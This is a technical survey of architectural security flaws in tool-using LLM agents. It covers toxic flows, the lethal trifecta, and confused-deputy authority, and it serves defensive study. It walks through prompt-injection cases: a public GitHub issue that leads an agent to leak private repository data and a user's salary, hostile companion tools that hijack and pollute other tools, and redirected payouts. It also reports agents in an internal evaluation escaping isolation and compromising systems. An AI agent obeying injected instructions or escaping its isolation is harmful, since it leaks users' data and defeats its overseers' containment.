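# Architectural security flaws in tool-using LLM agents that runtime input filtering cannot detect

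## How a tool-using agent is built and what counts as an architectural flaw

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, searches the web or sends an email. A language model without tools only produces text, but a mistaken or manipulated output from an agent can delete a file or send private data to a stranger.

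Some security flaws in agents are architectural, meaning they come from how developers combine tools, permissions and data flows. These flaws are built into the agent's code, permissions or connections, so they remain whatever text arrives. A common defence, the runtime input filter, is a classifier or rule that inspects only the text entering the agent while it runs and passes or blocks it based on content. What the filter can catch depends on which text reaches it, and that depends on how the agent runs.

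### The agent loop

A tool-using agent has a model and a harness, an ordinary program that passes text to the model, runs the tool calls it outputs and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents for other purposes run the same basic loop. For example, an office assistant might have tools to search the user's inbox, send email, read files in a folder of documents and search the web. The user asks it to check whether a builder's invoice matches the quote on file and to reply to the builder.

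The harness first assembles a prompt, the complete text the model receives. It contains the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation history and the user's new request. In Codex, every message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A tool definition consists of a name, a short plain-language description and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. The weather tool in Bolin's example has a name, one line about weather alerts and two required numbers, latitude and longitude.

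Software then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens one after another. Each run of the model, called a model turn, ends in either an answer or a request for a tool call. For the invoice, the first model turn ends in a request to search the inbox for the builder's name. This request is only structured text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet.

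The agent acts when the harness carries out that request by running the inbox tool with the user's credentials. The tool returns the text of the builder's email, and the harness appends it to the prompt. The next model turn starts from this longer prompt and ends in a request to read the quote from the folder. Later turns might produce requests to search the web for the current tax rate and then to send the reply. The loop stops when a model turn produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

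Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops. Each result lengthens the prompt. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the conversation so far. A sentence from the builder's email can therefore still influence the model many turns after the email arrived.

The model chooses among tools by their descriptions and normally receives none of their code, so it has no information about anything the code does that the description omits. Nothing in a deployed agent requires a tool's description and code to agree (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026, *ACaM*). Protection can also differ between tools within one agent. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other providers must enforce their own limits.

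Many of those outside tools are provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that gives the harness a list of tools with their descriptions and runs the tools on request. The server can change that list during a conversation. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

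### Prompt injection

Tool results and instructions end up in the same prompt, so anyone who controls a tool result can try to put instructions in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it has two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user enters text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so their author needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction. Anyone who can write to the office assistant's inbox can attempt the same.

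Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" to mean getting a model to break its safety policies. An attacker may use prompt injection to do that, but also to steal data or misuse a tool, and the injected text may contain nothing a safety policy would forbid. For example, a request to forward a document is ordinary, and its harm depends on who made it and which document it concerns.

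Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a field on a web page, and the database executes it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database can never interpret a value as a command.

Language models do not separate data from instructions internally. As David C explains, a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whatever its source. Developers can assign roles to messages or wrap outside content in markers, but these labels work only as far as the model's training makes it respect them. David C accepts that marking outside content makes injection harder, but it does not prevent injection for every input. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues report in *Agent Security is a Systems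 Problem* (2026) that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit markers. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. That conclusion is inferred from how current models work, so it does not rule out a different design that could.

### Where runtime input filters sit

A developer can place a filter wherever text enters the prompt, and vendors divide up the positions in slightly different ways. Microsoft, in the documentation for its Foundry platform, lists four points at which its classifiers can scan an agent: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page on the company's NeMo Guardrails library, adds a separate position for documents that a search component retrieves, and describes checks on input and output as the most common. Applied to the office assistant, the positions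 look like this:

| Position | What the check receives | Example from the invoice task | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The words the user typed | The request to compare invoice and quote | Runtime input filter |
| Retrieved content | Passages that a search component picked for the prompt | A paragraph from the document folder | Runtime input filter |
| Tool result | The text a tool returned | The builder's email, or a web page | Runtime input filter |
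| Tool call | The tool's name and the proposed arguments | The address and body of the reply | Check at the tool boundary |
| Final answer | The text meant for the user | A note that the two prices match | Output filter |

A filter on the user's message runs before the builder's email enters the prompt, so it cannot catch an instruction in that email. A filter on tool results receives the email and may detect an injection in it. But it examines the text, normally without access to the code of the tool that returned it or the agent's permissions, which limits what it can detect.

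Coverage also depends on configuration. Microsoft describes an agent whose developer has turned on a check for violent content in user input and output, but not in tool calls and tool responses. The platform then doesn't scan the calls or responses for violent content, even if the underlying model has a stricter setting, because the agent's settings override the model's. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* similarly warns that in a chain of agents, input checks run only for the first. Developers may also run an input check in parallel with the main model to save time, but the agent can then start work before the check finishes. A careful developer can close these gaps, so they are flaws in particular installations more than in filtering itself.

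Checks at the tool boundary, the point between the model's request for a tool call and the execution of that call, by contrast examine what the agent is about to do. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* documentation gives separate rules for outgoing calls and returning results. For an outgoing call, the software verifies that the tool's name is on the allowed list and that the arguments have the right format. For a returning result, it verifies that the result belongs to an earlier call and is well formed. Both rules check form, so a call that sends a document to a validly written email address passes regardless of who owns the address.

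Stricter checks at the tool boundary compare the call with rules about who may do what, or pause the run until a person approves the call. OpenAI advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put the validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A check there can stop a harmful call even when every earlier filter has passed the text that led to it.

### Defining an architectural flaw

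Santra and colleagues begin by asking what the whole system can "access, exfiltrate, and propagate". Exfiltrating data means sending it out of the system to someone who should not have it, and propagating data means passing it on inside the system, for instance into the agent's memory or to another tool. The answer covers everything the agent's code permits, including actions its developers never intended and nobody has seen it take. It doesn't depend on the trigger, since a malicious tool, an injected prompt and an honest mistake can all set off the same dangerous action if the code permits it. David C suggests estimating the answer roughly by imagining that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and working out the worst result.

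An email assistant has to be able to send email, so that capability alone is not a flaw. Identifying a flaw requires a statement of what the agent may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses a security policy, which is a set of constraints on actions and information flows that an authorised user, administrator or developer specifies. An architectural flaw is then a weakness in the agent's code, permissions or connections that leaves a forbidden action or flow possible, regardless of the text the agent receives. The policy is the difficult part of this definition because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges, how to verify that a written policy matches what the user wanted is an open research problem. Two competent reviewers may therefore disagree about whether an agent has a flaw.

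Analysts describe data flows in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a place where sensitive or untrusted data enters the system, and a sink is where data can leave or cause an action. For the office assistant, the document folder is a source of sensitive data and the web is a source of untrusted data. The inbox is both, because it holds private correspondence and strangers can write to it. The tool that sends email is a sink, and so is web search, because its queries go to an outside service.

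Taint is a mark on data recording that it came from a sensitive or untrusted source. The mark travels with the data: if the assistant summarises the builder's email and saves the summary, the saved file carries the taint too. Sensitive and untrusted data need separate marks, for a reason that Santra and colleagues set out with a simple ordering of labels:

PUBLIC ⊑ INTERNAL ⊑ SECRET

When data with different labels mix, the result takes the highest label present. Text from a web page is PUBLIC, the lowest label. If an agent combines it with a SECRET password, the result becomes SECRET. That label correctly marks the result as sensitive but no longer shows that part of it came from an untrusted source. Santra and colleagues therefore trace data along two tracks. One checks whether secrets reach a sink, and the other checks whether untrusted data reaches the agent's memory, its shared state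 or the model's prompt.

Such tracing is harder in an agent than in ordinary software, where the code determines which component passes data to which. In an agent, the model's output determines the order of tool calls, which is known only at runtime. To avoid missing a path, an analyst has to assume that once tainted data is in the prompt, any tool the model can call may receive it. This assumption produces some false alarms because it includes paths that no real run would take.

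An agent can also fail in several ways that are not architectural flaws. Suppose the office assistant confuses two people with the same surname and sends the quote to the wrong one. Choosing the wrong recipient is the model's mistake in a single run, and a better model might not make it. The email tool's ability to send any file in the folder to any address is a property of the agent, present both before and after the mistake.

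An injection is also an event, and its effect depends on the system that receives it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An agent can also take a dangerous action without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident that occurred while OpenAI was internally evaluating agents with reduced safeguards in the model. The agents got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

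A bug confined to one tool may or may not be an architectural flaw. A currency converter that rounds wrongly gives the user bad figures, but it is not an architectural flaw because it opens no new route to data or actions. Santra and colleagues, however, found an agent in which an optional authentication check let a user obtain other customers' records. That defect counts as architectural because it enlarged what the agent as a whole could access and disclose, even though the programmer could fix it in one place and an ordinary code review might well have caught it.

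### Hard cases

Some agents load files unsafely at startup. Python programs often store objects in a format called pickle, and loading a pickle file can execute code contained in it. Santra and colleagues confirmed the problem in two agents, one that loads a pickled object and one that loads a stored search index. If someone tampers with either file, their code runs when the agent starts. This happens before there is any prompt, so neither an input filter nor the model can stop it.

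This weakness counts as an architectural flaw because it is built into the agent's code, even if it can also be seen as an old software vulnerability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would probably leave it out of their survey, which includes classical vulnerabilities only where the language model changes the attack's path or impact. The definition used here has no such condition. An attacker who can write to the file on the same machine can run code inside a program that may hold the user's credentials. If only the developer can write to it, the unsafe loading step is still bad practice but gives an outsider no way in.

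An unsandboxed code interpreter is harder to classify because it does nothing until the model decides to use it, so one might blame the model for not refusing. Some agents have a tool that executes Python inside the agent's own process, with the agent's access to files and credentials. In three of the agents that Santra and colleagues tested, untrusted input such as a search result or a user's question could lead the model to run an attacker's code there. The attacks worked against a small open model with little safety training and against Claude Haiku 4.5, which blocked the blunt attempts but complied with subtler ones. The researchers did not try larger models, so their results don't show how often a stronger one would refuse.

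A more resistant model would reduce the risk without removing the flaw. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. Such a model lowers the likelihood, but the interpreter can still do the same things once it runs. One of the three agents used an interpreter from DSPy, a framework for building applications on language models. Up to version 2.5, this interpreter ran inside the agent's process, and later versions sandbox it. Sandboxing restricts what the code can reach and requires no change to the model or any prompt.

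The definition must also handle a well-built agent that has to read the open web. Untrusted text reaches the model because reading it is the agent's purpose, and tightening the agent's permissions will not prevent this. Santra and colleagues call indirect prompt injection "open by construction" for this reason, and their analyser reports the exposure but leaves the remedy to developers. If exposure alone counted as an architectural flaw, every web-reading agent would have one, and the term would not separate badly built agents from well-built ones.

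It is more useful to ask what untrusted text can cause once it is in the prompt. If an agent only searches the web and summarises what it finds, with no private data and no tool that sends or changes anything, an injected instruction can corrupt the summary, which may harm a user who relies on it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the policy, and for some uses it will not be. But the instruction cannot make the agent disclose a document it has no access to. If a developer adds the inbox, the document folder and the tool for sending email, the same web page can make the agent disclose private data, even though each tool works exactly as described.

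## Tools that are safe one by one and unsafe together

Software teams usually review the security of components one at a time. For the office assistant, a reviewer would check that each tool has a legitimate purpose, works as described and has only the permissions it needs. Every tool could pass this review and the set could still leak private data. This is a problem of composition, because a system can lack a property that each of its parts has.

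*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the document and to send messages, so each call passes its own check. No check covers whether the document's contents may go to that address.

### A leak that needs three tools

Santra and colleagues describe a data leak that requires three of an agent's tools. A caching tool reads an API key, a password that lets a program use an online service, and saves it in shared state, a store that all the agent's tools can use. A logging tool writes the shared state to a log file, and an uploading tool sends that file to a remote debugging service. If the agent calls the tools in that order, the debugging service receives a key it doesn't need.

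No single tool contains a complete path from a secret to an outside destination. The caching tool handles the key but doesn't send it anywhere. The logging tool only copies data from one local place to another. The uploading tool sends data out, but nothing in its code refers to a key. The path exists only when the agent has all three tools, and a model could follow it during an ordinary debugging task, without any attacker involved.

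Santra and colleagues also give a two-tool version in code. One tool fetches news headlines and stores the user's language and the token for the news service in the shared state. The other tool, described as syncing the user's preferences, sends the whole shared state to a preferences server. A reviewer who reads only the sync tool finds one line that appears to match its description. Whether that line is dangerous depends on what other tools have stored. The programmer could fix it by sending only the language setting.

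Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the general result with sets. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ are harmless capabilities, f is a forbidden one, and having both u₁ and u₂ makes f possible. Write cl(A) for everything an agent can reach if it starts with the capabilities in A:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent can reach f with both capabilities but not with either one alone. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied for decades how separate privileges combine into larger ones. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% contained a step requiring several capabilities at once. That figure describes how ordinary tasks are structured, not how often a combination is dangerous.

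If a set of tools is safe, any part of it is also safe, because the full set can do everything its parts can. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes this point about agent skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. A developer can therefore remove a tool from a safe set without a new review, but adding one requires a review.

### The lethal trifecta

The leaked key was an accident, but an outsider who wants to steal data needs a way to steer the agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three abilities that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He defines untrusted content as any text or image an attacker can get in front of the model. External communication includes making web requests, loading images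 and showing the user a link to click, since the address of an image or link can carry data.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. That remedy works when one company controls all the tools. But a user who connects an email tool from one provider to a web tool from another can recreate the trifecta, and neither provider can prevent it. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely.

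Willison presents the trifecta as a condition for data theft, but other harms can occur without all three elements. Suppose the office assistant can read web pages and delete files but cannot send anything out. An injected instruction could make it delete the document folder without the attacker ever seeing the files. A payment tool does contact the outside world, but its misuse could lose money even if the agent had no private data to disclose. The leaked key, by contrast, required no untrusted content.

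| Harm | Untrusted content | Private data | Outward channel for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger steals a document through an injected instruction | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| An injected instruction deletes files | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| An injected instruction triggers a payment | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A log file carries a key to a debugging service | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

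Removing one part of the trifecta therefore protects against data theft by prompt injection, but an agent that can delete data or make payments needs separate limits on those actions. Some later schemes cover such actions. The scanner from Snyk Labs, the research arm of the security company Snyk, has a "destructive" label for tools in addition to "sensitive" and "public", and Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" groups changing state with communicating externally.

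### Toxic flows

An agent can have all three abilities in the trifecta without any path that joins them. For example, a harness could switch off every outward channel as soon as untrusted text enters the prompt. A toxic flow is a path through an agent's tools that combines untrusted content, sensitive data and an outward channel. Looking for toxic flows is more precise than counting abilities, but the reviewer has to know how data moves between the tools.

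The term "toxic flow" comes from the security company Invariant Labs, now part of Snyk. The company uses it more broadly, for any sequence of tool calls that would violate security, including one that runs malicious code. Invariant Labs (2025) calls the trifecta "one particular instance". If a web page caused an agent to delete files, the tool calls would be a toxic flow in this broader sense but not in the narrower one.

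Different tools can fill the same role in a flow. Snyk Labs analysed an agent that read tickets from Jira, a system for tracking work, and could also read local files and make web requests. Replacing the tickets with public proposals for code changes, or the files with a database, would produce the same kind of flow. Blocking one tool may therefore leave the flow open through another.

### The GitHub MCP case

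In May 2025 Invariant Labs reported a toxic flow involving GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work on GitHub through a user's account. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, and read the pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to the code.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack on a user who has public and private repositories and connects Claude Desktop to the GitHub MCP server. An attacker files an issue containing an injected instruction on a public repository. When the user later asks the agent to look at the open issues there, the agent reads the attacker's issue, collects data from the private repositories and puts it into a pull request on the public one. When Invariant Labs tried this on a demonstration account with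 Claude 4 Opus, the agent disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The flow combined three permissions, each with an ordinary purpose. The agent could read public issues because project owners want help sorting the reports that strangers submit. It could read private repositories because the user's work was there. It could open pull requests because that is how programmers submit changes. One connection to the user's account supplied all three, so the user didn't have to combine servers from different providers. Willison applied the phrase "lethal trifecta" to this case on the day of the disclosure, in a note on *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

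The user could have interrupted the flow, because Claude Desktop asks them to confirm each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching them.

None of the tools was malicious or broken. Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural, not a flaw in the server's code, and concludes that GitHub alone cannot resolve it by patching the server. The evidence fits that diagnosis, but changes to the server can still help. Although a server can't detect what other tools an agent has, it can limit the text it returns from strangers, and GitHub later added an option to do so.

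Invariant Labs recommended giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and monitoring its connections continuously, and promoted its own products for both. Its example access rule limits each session to one repository by blocking calls to any repository other than the first one used. This would have stopped the demonstrated theft however the attacker had worded the issue, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a library and a program that uses it. Because the rule covers only repository actions, an agent with a separate email tool would need another rule for email.

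### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub has since added several controls to the server, including one announced in August that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This scanning can stop an agent from publishing a password, but not a salary or a plan to move house, because those are not credentials.

In December GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. For public repositories, it withholds issues, comments and pull requests by people who lack permission to change the code. This removes most of the untrusted content from the flow, but also makes the agent much less useful for sorting bug reports from the public. The same release strips invisible characters and other hidden text by default, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain, visible English.

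The December release also lets users load individual tools. A user who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of the 27 that the previous groupings would have loaded. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the prompt, but it also leaves the agent fewer tools to combine. In January GitHub (2026) began automatically filtering tools by the permissions of the user's access token, but a user whose token has broad permissions still gets many tools.

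By May 2026 the server's code also included labels that mark each tool result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026). The labels block nothing unless a separate service enforces them.

The same pattern appeared in July 2026 in another GitHub product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents that handle repository tasks automatically. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the security company Noma tested a workflow that read newly assigned issues, had access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and posted comments in reply. An outsider's issue instructed the agent to copy an introductory file from a private repository into a public comment, and the agent did so without human approval.

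GitHub had recognised this outward channel four months earlier, when its *Under the hood* (2026) noted that a manipulated agent could upload secrets to the web or place them in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub put the agent behind a firewall, which limits uploads to the web, but an agent whose job is to comment on public issues must be able to post there. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a further control, which withholds content from the agent based on how much the repository's maintainers trust its author. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks across repositories, because the system tracks private data but does not yet control where it goes.

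Noma proposed that GitHub's documentation include a warning about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported at the time that GitHub had not added it.

### When one of the tools is hostile

In both GitHub cases, the attack came from content that benign tools read. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues examined agents in which one of the tools is itself malicious. This can happen because developers often import tools in bundles, and some public collections accept tools without vetting them.

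Models choose tools by their descriptions, and a hostile tool can exploit this. If it is described as preparing the input for a popular tool or checking that tool's output, the model may call it just before or after the popular one. Li and colleagues call this hijacking. The hostile tool can then harvest data that other tools handle, or pollute their inputs and results. In one of their runs, a hostile tool changed the stock symbol in a request about Netflix to Nike's. An agent trading on the resulting price could lose money even if it had no private data and no way to send any out.

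Li and colleagues built a scanner, Chord, to test how easily this happens. They collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. After excluding tools that required paid accounts or elaborate setup, they had 66 they could run. For each one, Chord generated a hostile companion tool and gave an agent running on GPT-4o tasks that called for the tested tool. It ran five rounds with the companion designed to run before the tested tool and five with it designed to run after. If hijacking succeeded, Chord then tested harvesting and polluting in the same way.

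A tool counted as susceptible if the attack succeeded in at least one round in either position. Li and colleagues found 50 of the 66 tools susceptible to hijacking, 48 to data harvesting and 45 to data pollution, and confirmed the results by hand. A companion could collect data such as physical addresses, medical search queries and the contents of documents.

A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in only one of five rounds, but hijacking usually succeeded much more often. Among the LangChain tools that Chord hijacked, the median success rate was 100% with the companion placed before the tool and 60% with it placed after. Polluting was less reliable. It succeeded in two or more of the five rounds for half of the susceptible LangChain and LlamaIndex tools, and in only one round for the rest.

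Li and colleagues also tried four published defences on a sample of ten tools. One was a classifier that inspects tool results for injected instructions. When the companion was placed before the tested tool, hijacking succeeded in 77.8% of attempts without any defence and in 76.9% with the classifier. They argue that the companion's output suits the task and so contains nothing abnormal to detect. The sample is too small to rank the four defences, but none came close to stopping the attack.

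The study shows that a benign tool's behaviour in an agent depends on which other tools are present. Chord supplied the malicious companion tool in every test, so the figures don't show how many real agents have one, nor do they mean that three quarters of agent tools contain a bug. Li and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound because a better companion might succeed where Chord's failed, but that applies only to the 66 tools they ran, not the 215 they left out.

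The results also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues reused the LangChain companions with other models, hijacking by a companion placed before the tested tool succeeded in 57.9% of attempts with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama-4-Scout, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o. They attribute the difference to weaker reasoning, because a model that fails to grasp how two tools relate is less likely to call the companion. Some of the difference may instead arise because Chord refined the companions against GPT-4o. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have quite different rates.

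### Paths nobody drew

In the frameworks that Li and colleagues studied, tools cannot read one another's results directly. The companion tools got the data through the prompt, because the model passed it to them as arguments. GitHub accounts for such copying by labeling an entire search result private if any of the searched repositories is private. The reason given on pkg.go.dev is that once items share the agent's context, "they can be copied anywhere together".

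Other connections between tools bypass the prompt. Santra and colleagues list shared variables, files, databases and environment variables (settings a program reads from its surroundings). A developer's diagram of an agent typically has an arrow from the model to each tool, but it would have none from the caching tool to the uploading tool, because neither calls the other. Shared code has a similar effect. If two tools use the same helper function and a programmer extends it for one of them, the other gains the new capability too.

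Files and memory also connect sessions that appear separate. Under the rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, an agent that can save notes could still copy a passage from a private repository in one session and publish it to a public repository in a later one. Each session would comply with the rule. To prevent this, the developer would have to track where the notes came from or erase them between sessions.

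Even a safeguard can introduce a path of this kind. In June 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) recorded a flaw in the lockdown mode of GitHub's MCP server. When several people used one copy of the server over the web, it kept a single store of repository access information, which it filled using the credentials of whoever had connected first. Lockdown checks for everyone else then ran with that person's credentials, although none of these users had chosen to share anything with the others. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the check could give the wrong answer and pass an outsider's text to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* advises updating to version 1.1.2.

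### What one more tool can change

The effect of adding a tool depends on which tools the agent already has. If u tools bring in untrusted content, p tools read private data and s tools can send data out, there are u × p × s ways to choose one tool for each role. An agent with u = 2, p = 5 and s = 0 has no such combinations. Adding an email tool creates 10, and adding a web request tool as well raises the number to 20. Not every combination will be a working toxic flow, and one tool can fill several roles. But the email tool gives an attacker a possible use for all seven existing tools, even though their code hasn't changed.

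Invariant Labs concludes that a reviewer must consider all possible combinations of an agent's tools. For the 27 tools in the GitHub example, that would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations. In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another away, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. If one fast calculation finds the full set safe, the reviewer doesn't need to check the smaller sets.

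The calculation needs a complete list of how capabilities combine, which is hard to supply. For the leaked key, someone would have to know that the caching tool puts the key in the shared state, which no description mentions. The facts can also change after the review. MCP allows tool lists to change, and Li and colleagues found that a hostile tool can present a harmless description at first and later load a different one from its own server. A developer who approved the original tools may then be running different ones without having installed anything.

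## Authority that the agent lends to others

In the GitHub attack, the stranger who filed the issue had no access to the user's private repositories, but the agent did, and it used that access for the stranger. Since long before language models, security researchers have used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

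*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also wrote to a file called STAT, in the system directory SYSX, where it kept statistics on which language features people used. So that it could write to STAT, the operators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

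The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't reject every file outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't reject everything in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access there. It could reject the name BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when the programmer wrote it, but became unsafe when the operators granted the licence for an unrelated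 purpose.

Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It needed the licence to write statistics and the user's own permission to write debugging information. When it opened a file, it could not tell the operating system which of the two to apply, so the system allowed access if either one permitted it. The developers later added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

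### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which means permissions that a program can use no matter who prompted the action. Access lists, which record the users or programs that may use a resource, make ambient authority easy to create. When a program requests a resource by name, the system checks whether the program is on the list. The program can therefore use its own permission on a resource that someone else named.

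A capability, in the security sense, is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. (Spera's model uses the word more loosely, for anything an agent can do.) In Hardy's solution, the compiler has one capability for STAT and receives another from the user for the debugging file, and it must specify which one to use each time it writes. In the modern version in UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, the program that launches the compiler first opens the debugging file, then passes the open file to the compiler. A user who may not write to BILL cannot open it, and so cannot pass it to the compiler.

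Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, so a capability is more than a rewritten access list.

### From the compiler to the agent

The office assistant logs in to the inbox and the document folder with the user's credentials. If the builder's email contains an instruction to forward a confidential contract to another address and the model follows it, the harness runs the email tool. The email service checks the user's credentials and sends the contract, but it has no information about whether the instruction came from the user or from the builder's email.

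| | Tymshare's compiler | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A licence to write in SYSX | The user's login for email and files |
| Person who lacks it | The user who named BILL | The stranger who wrote the email |
| What that person supplies | A file name | Text that the model may follow |
| What the system checks | The compiler's licence | The user's credentials |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three common software packages for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are permitted. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that a format check would not have stopped and that redirected a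 merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

The analogy with the compiler is imperfect because a compiler does the same thing every time it receives the same file name, whereas an agent's response to an injected instruction varies with the model and the wording. Mellafe Zuvic reports that twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. Using a better model is therefore a partial remedy. It makes the agent a less easily confused deputy, but a low average gives no assurance about any particular attack.

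The compiler also had separate pieces of code for its two kinds of output and lacked only a way to declare which authority each one needed. An agent has no such separation, because the user's request and the builder's email are in the same prompt. If the agent has several capabilities, the model still chooses among them and may choose wrongly, so the protection comes from making each capability narrow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much. A capability that allows only a reply to the builder would prevent the contract from going to a third party, whatever the email said.

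Researchers also disagree about whose lack of authority counts. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem in terms of the agent's own user. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel database might ask an agent that has access to it for everyone's salary. Running the agent with the employee's permissions solves this, but it doesn't help with the builder's email, because the office assistant's user is allowed to read the contract. Hardy's broader description covers both situations, but a developer who has fixed the first may wrongly assume that the second is fixed too.

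### Capabilities that shrink as agents delegate

Many agents hand parts of a task to other agents, and authority can spread as they do. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies capabilities to this problem. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent passes the formatting to a helper. The helper's capability lists its purpose, the kinds of data the helper may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. Each must fall within the main agent's own capability. If the user cancels the task, the helper's capability lapses with the main agent's.

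A program outside the model checks every action against the capability. If text hidden in the contract leads the helper to request a transfer to an outside address, the program blocks it because the address isn't on the list. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 such attacks on each of two open models. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 attacks and the other in 44, and the program blocked every one of those actions. In a separate test with longer conversations, the leakage rate fell from 0.844 to 0.20 while the agents still completed their tasks.

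Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on the method. If an agent may send data to a destination that an outsider can observe, no capability check that ignores the content and amount of the data can prevent a leak there. The limit applies to replies to the builder. The assistant must be able to write to the builder, and a capability that permits a reply also permits one with the contract pasted into it.

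The check also depends on whoever writes the first grant. If that grant is too broad, every later one can be too. CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's plan from the data it reads, also uses capabilities, but attaches them to individual pieces of data.

### Excessive agency

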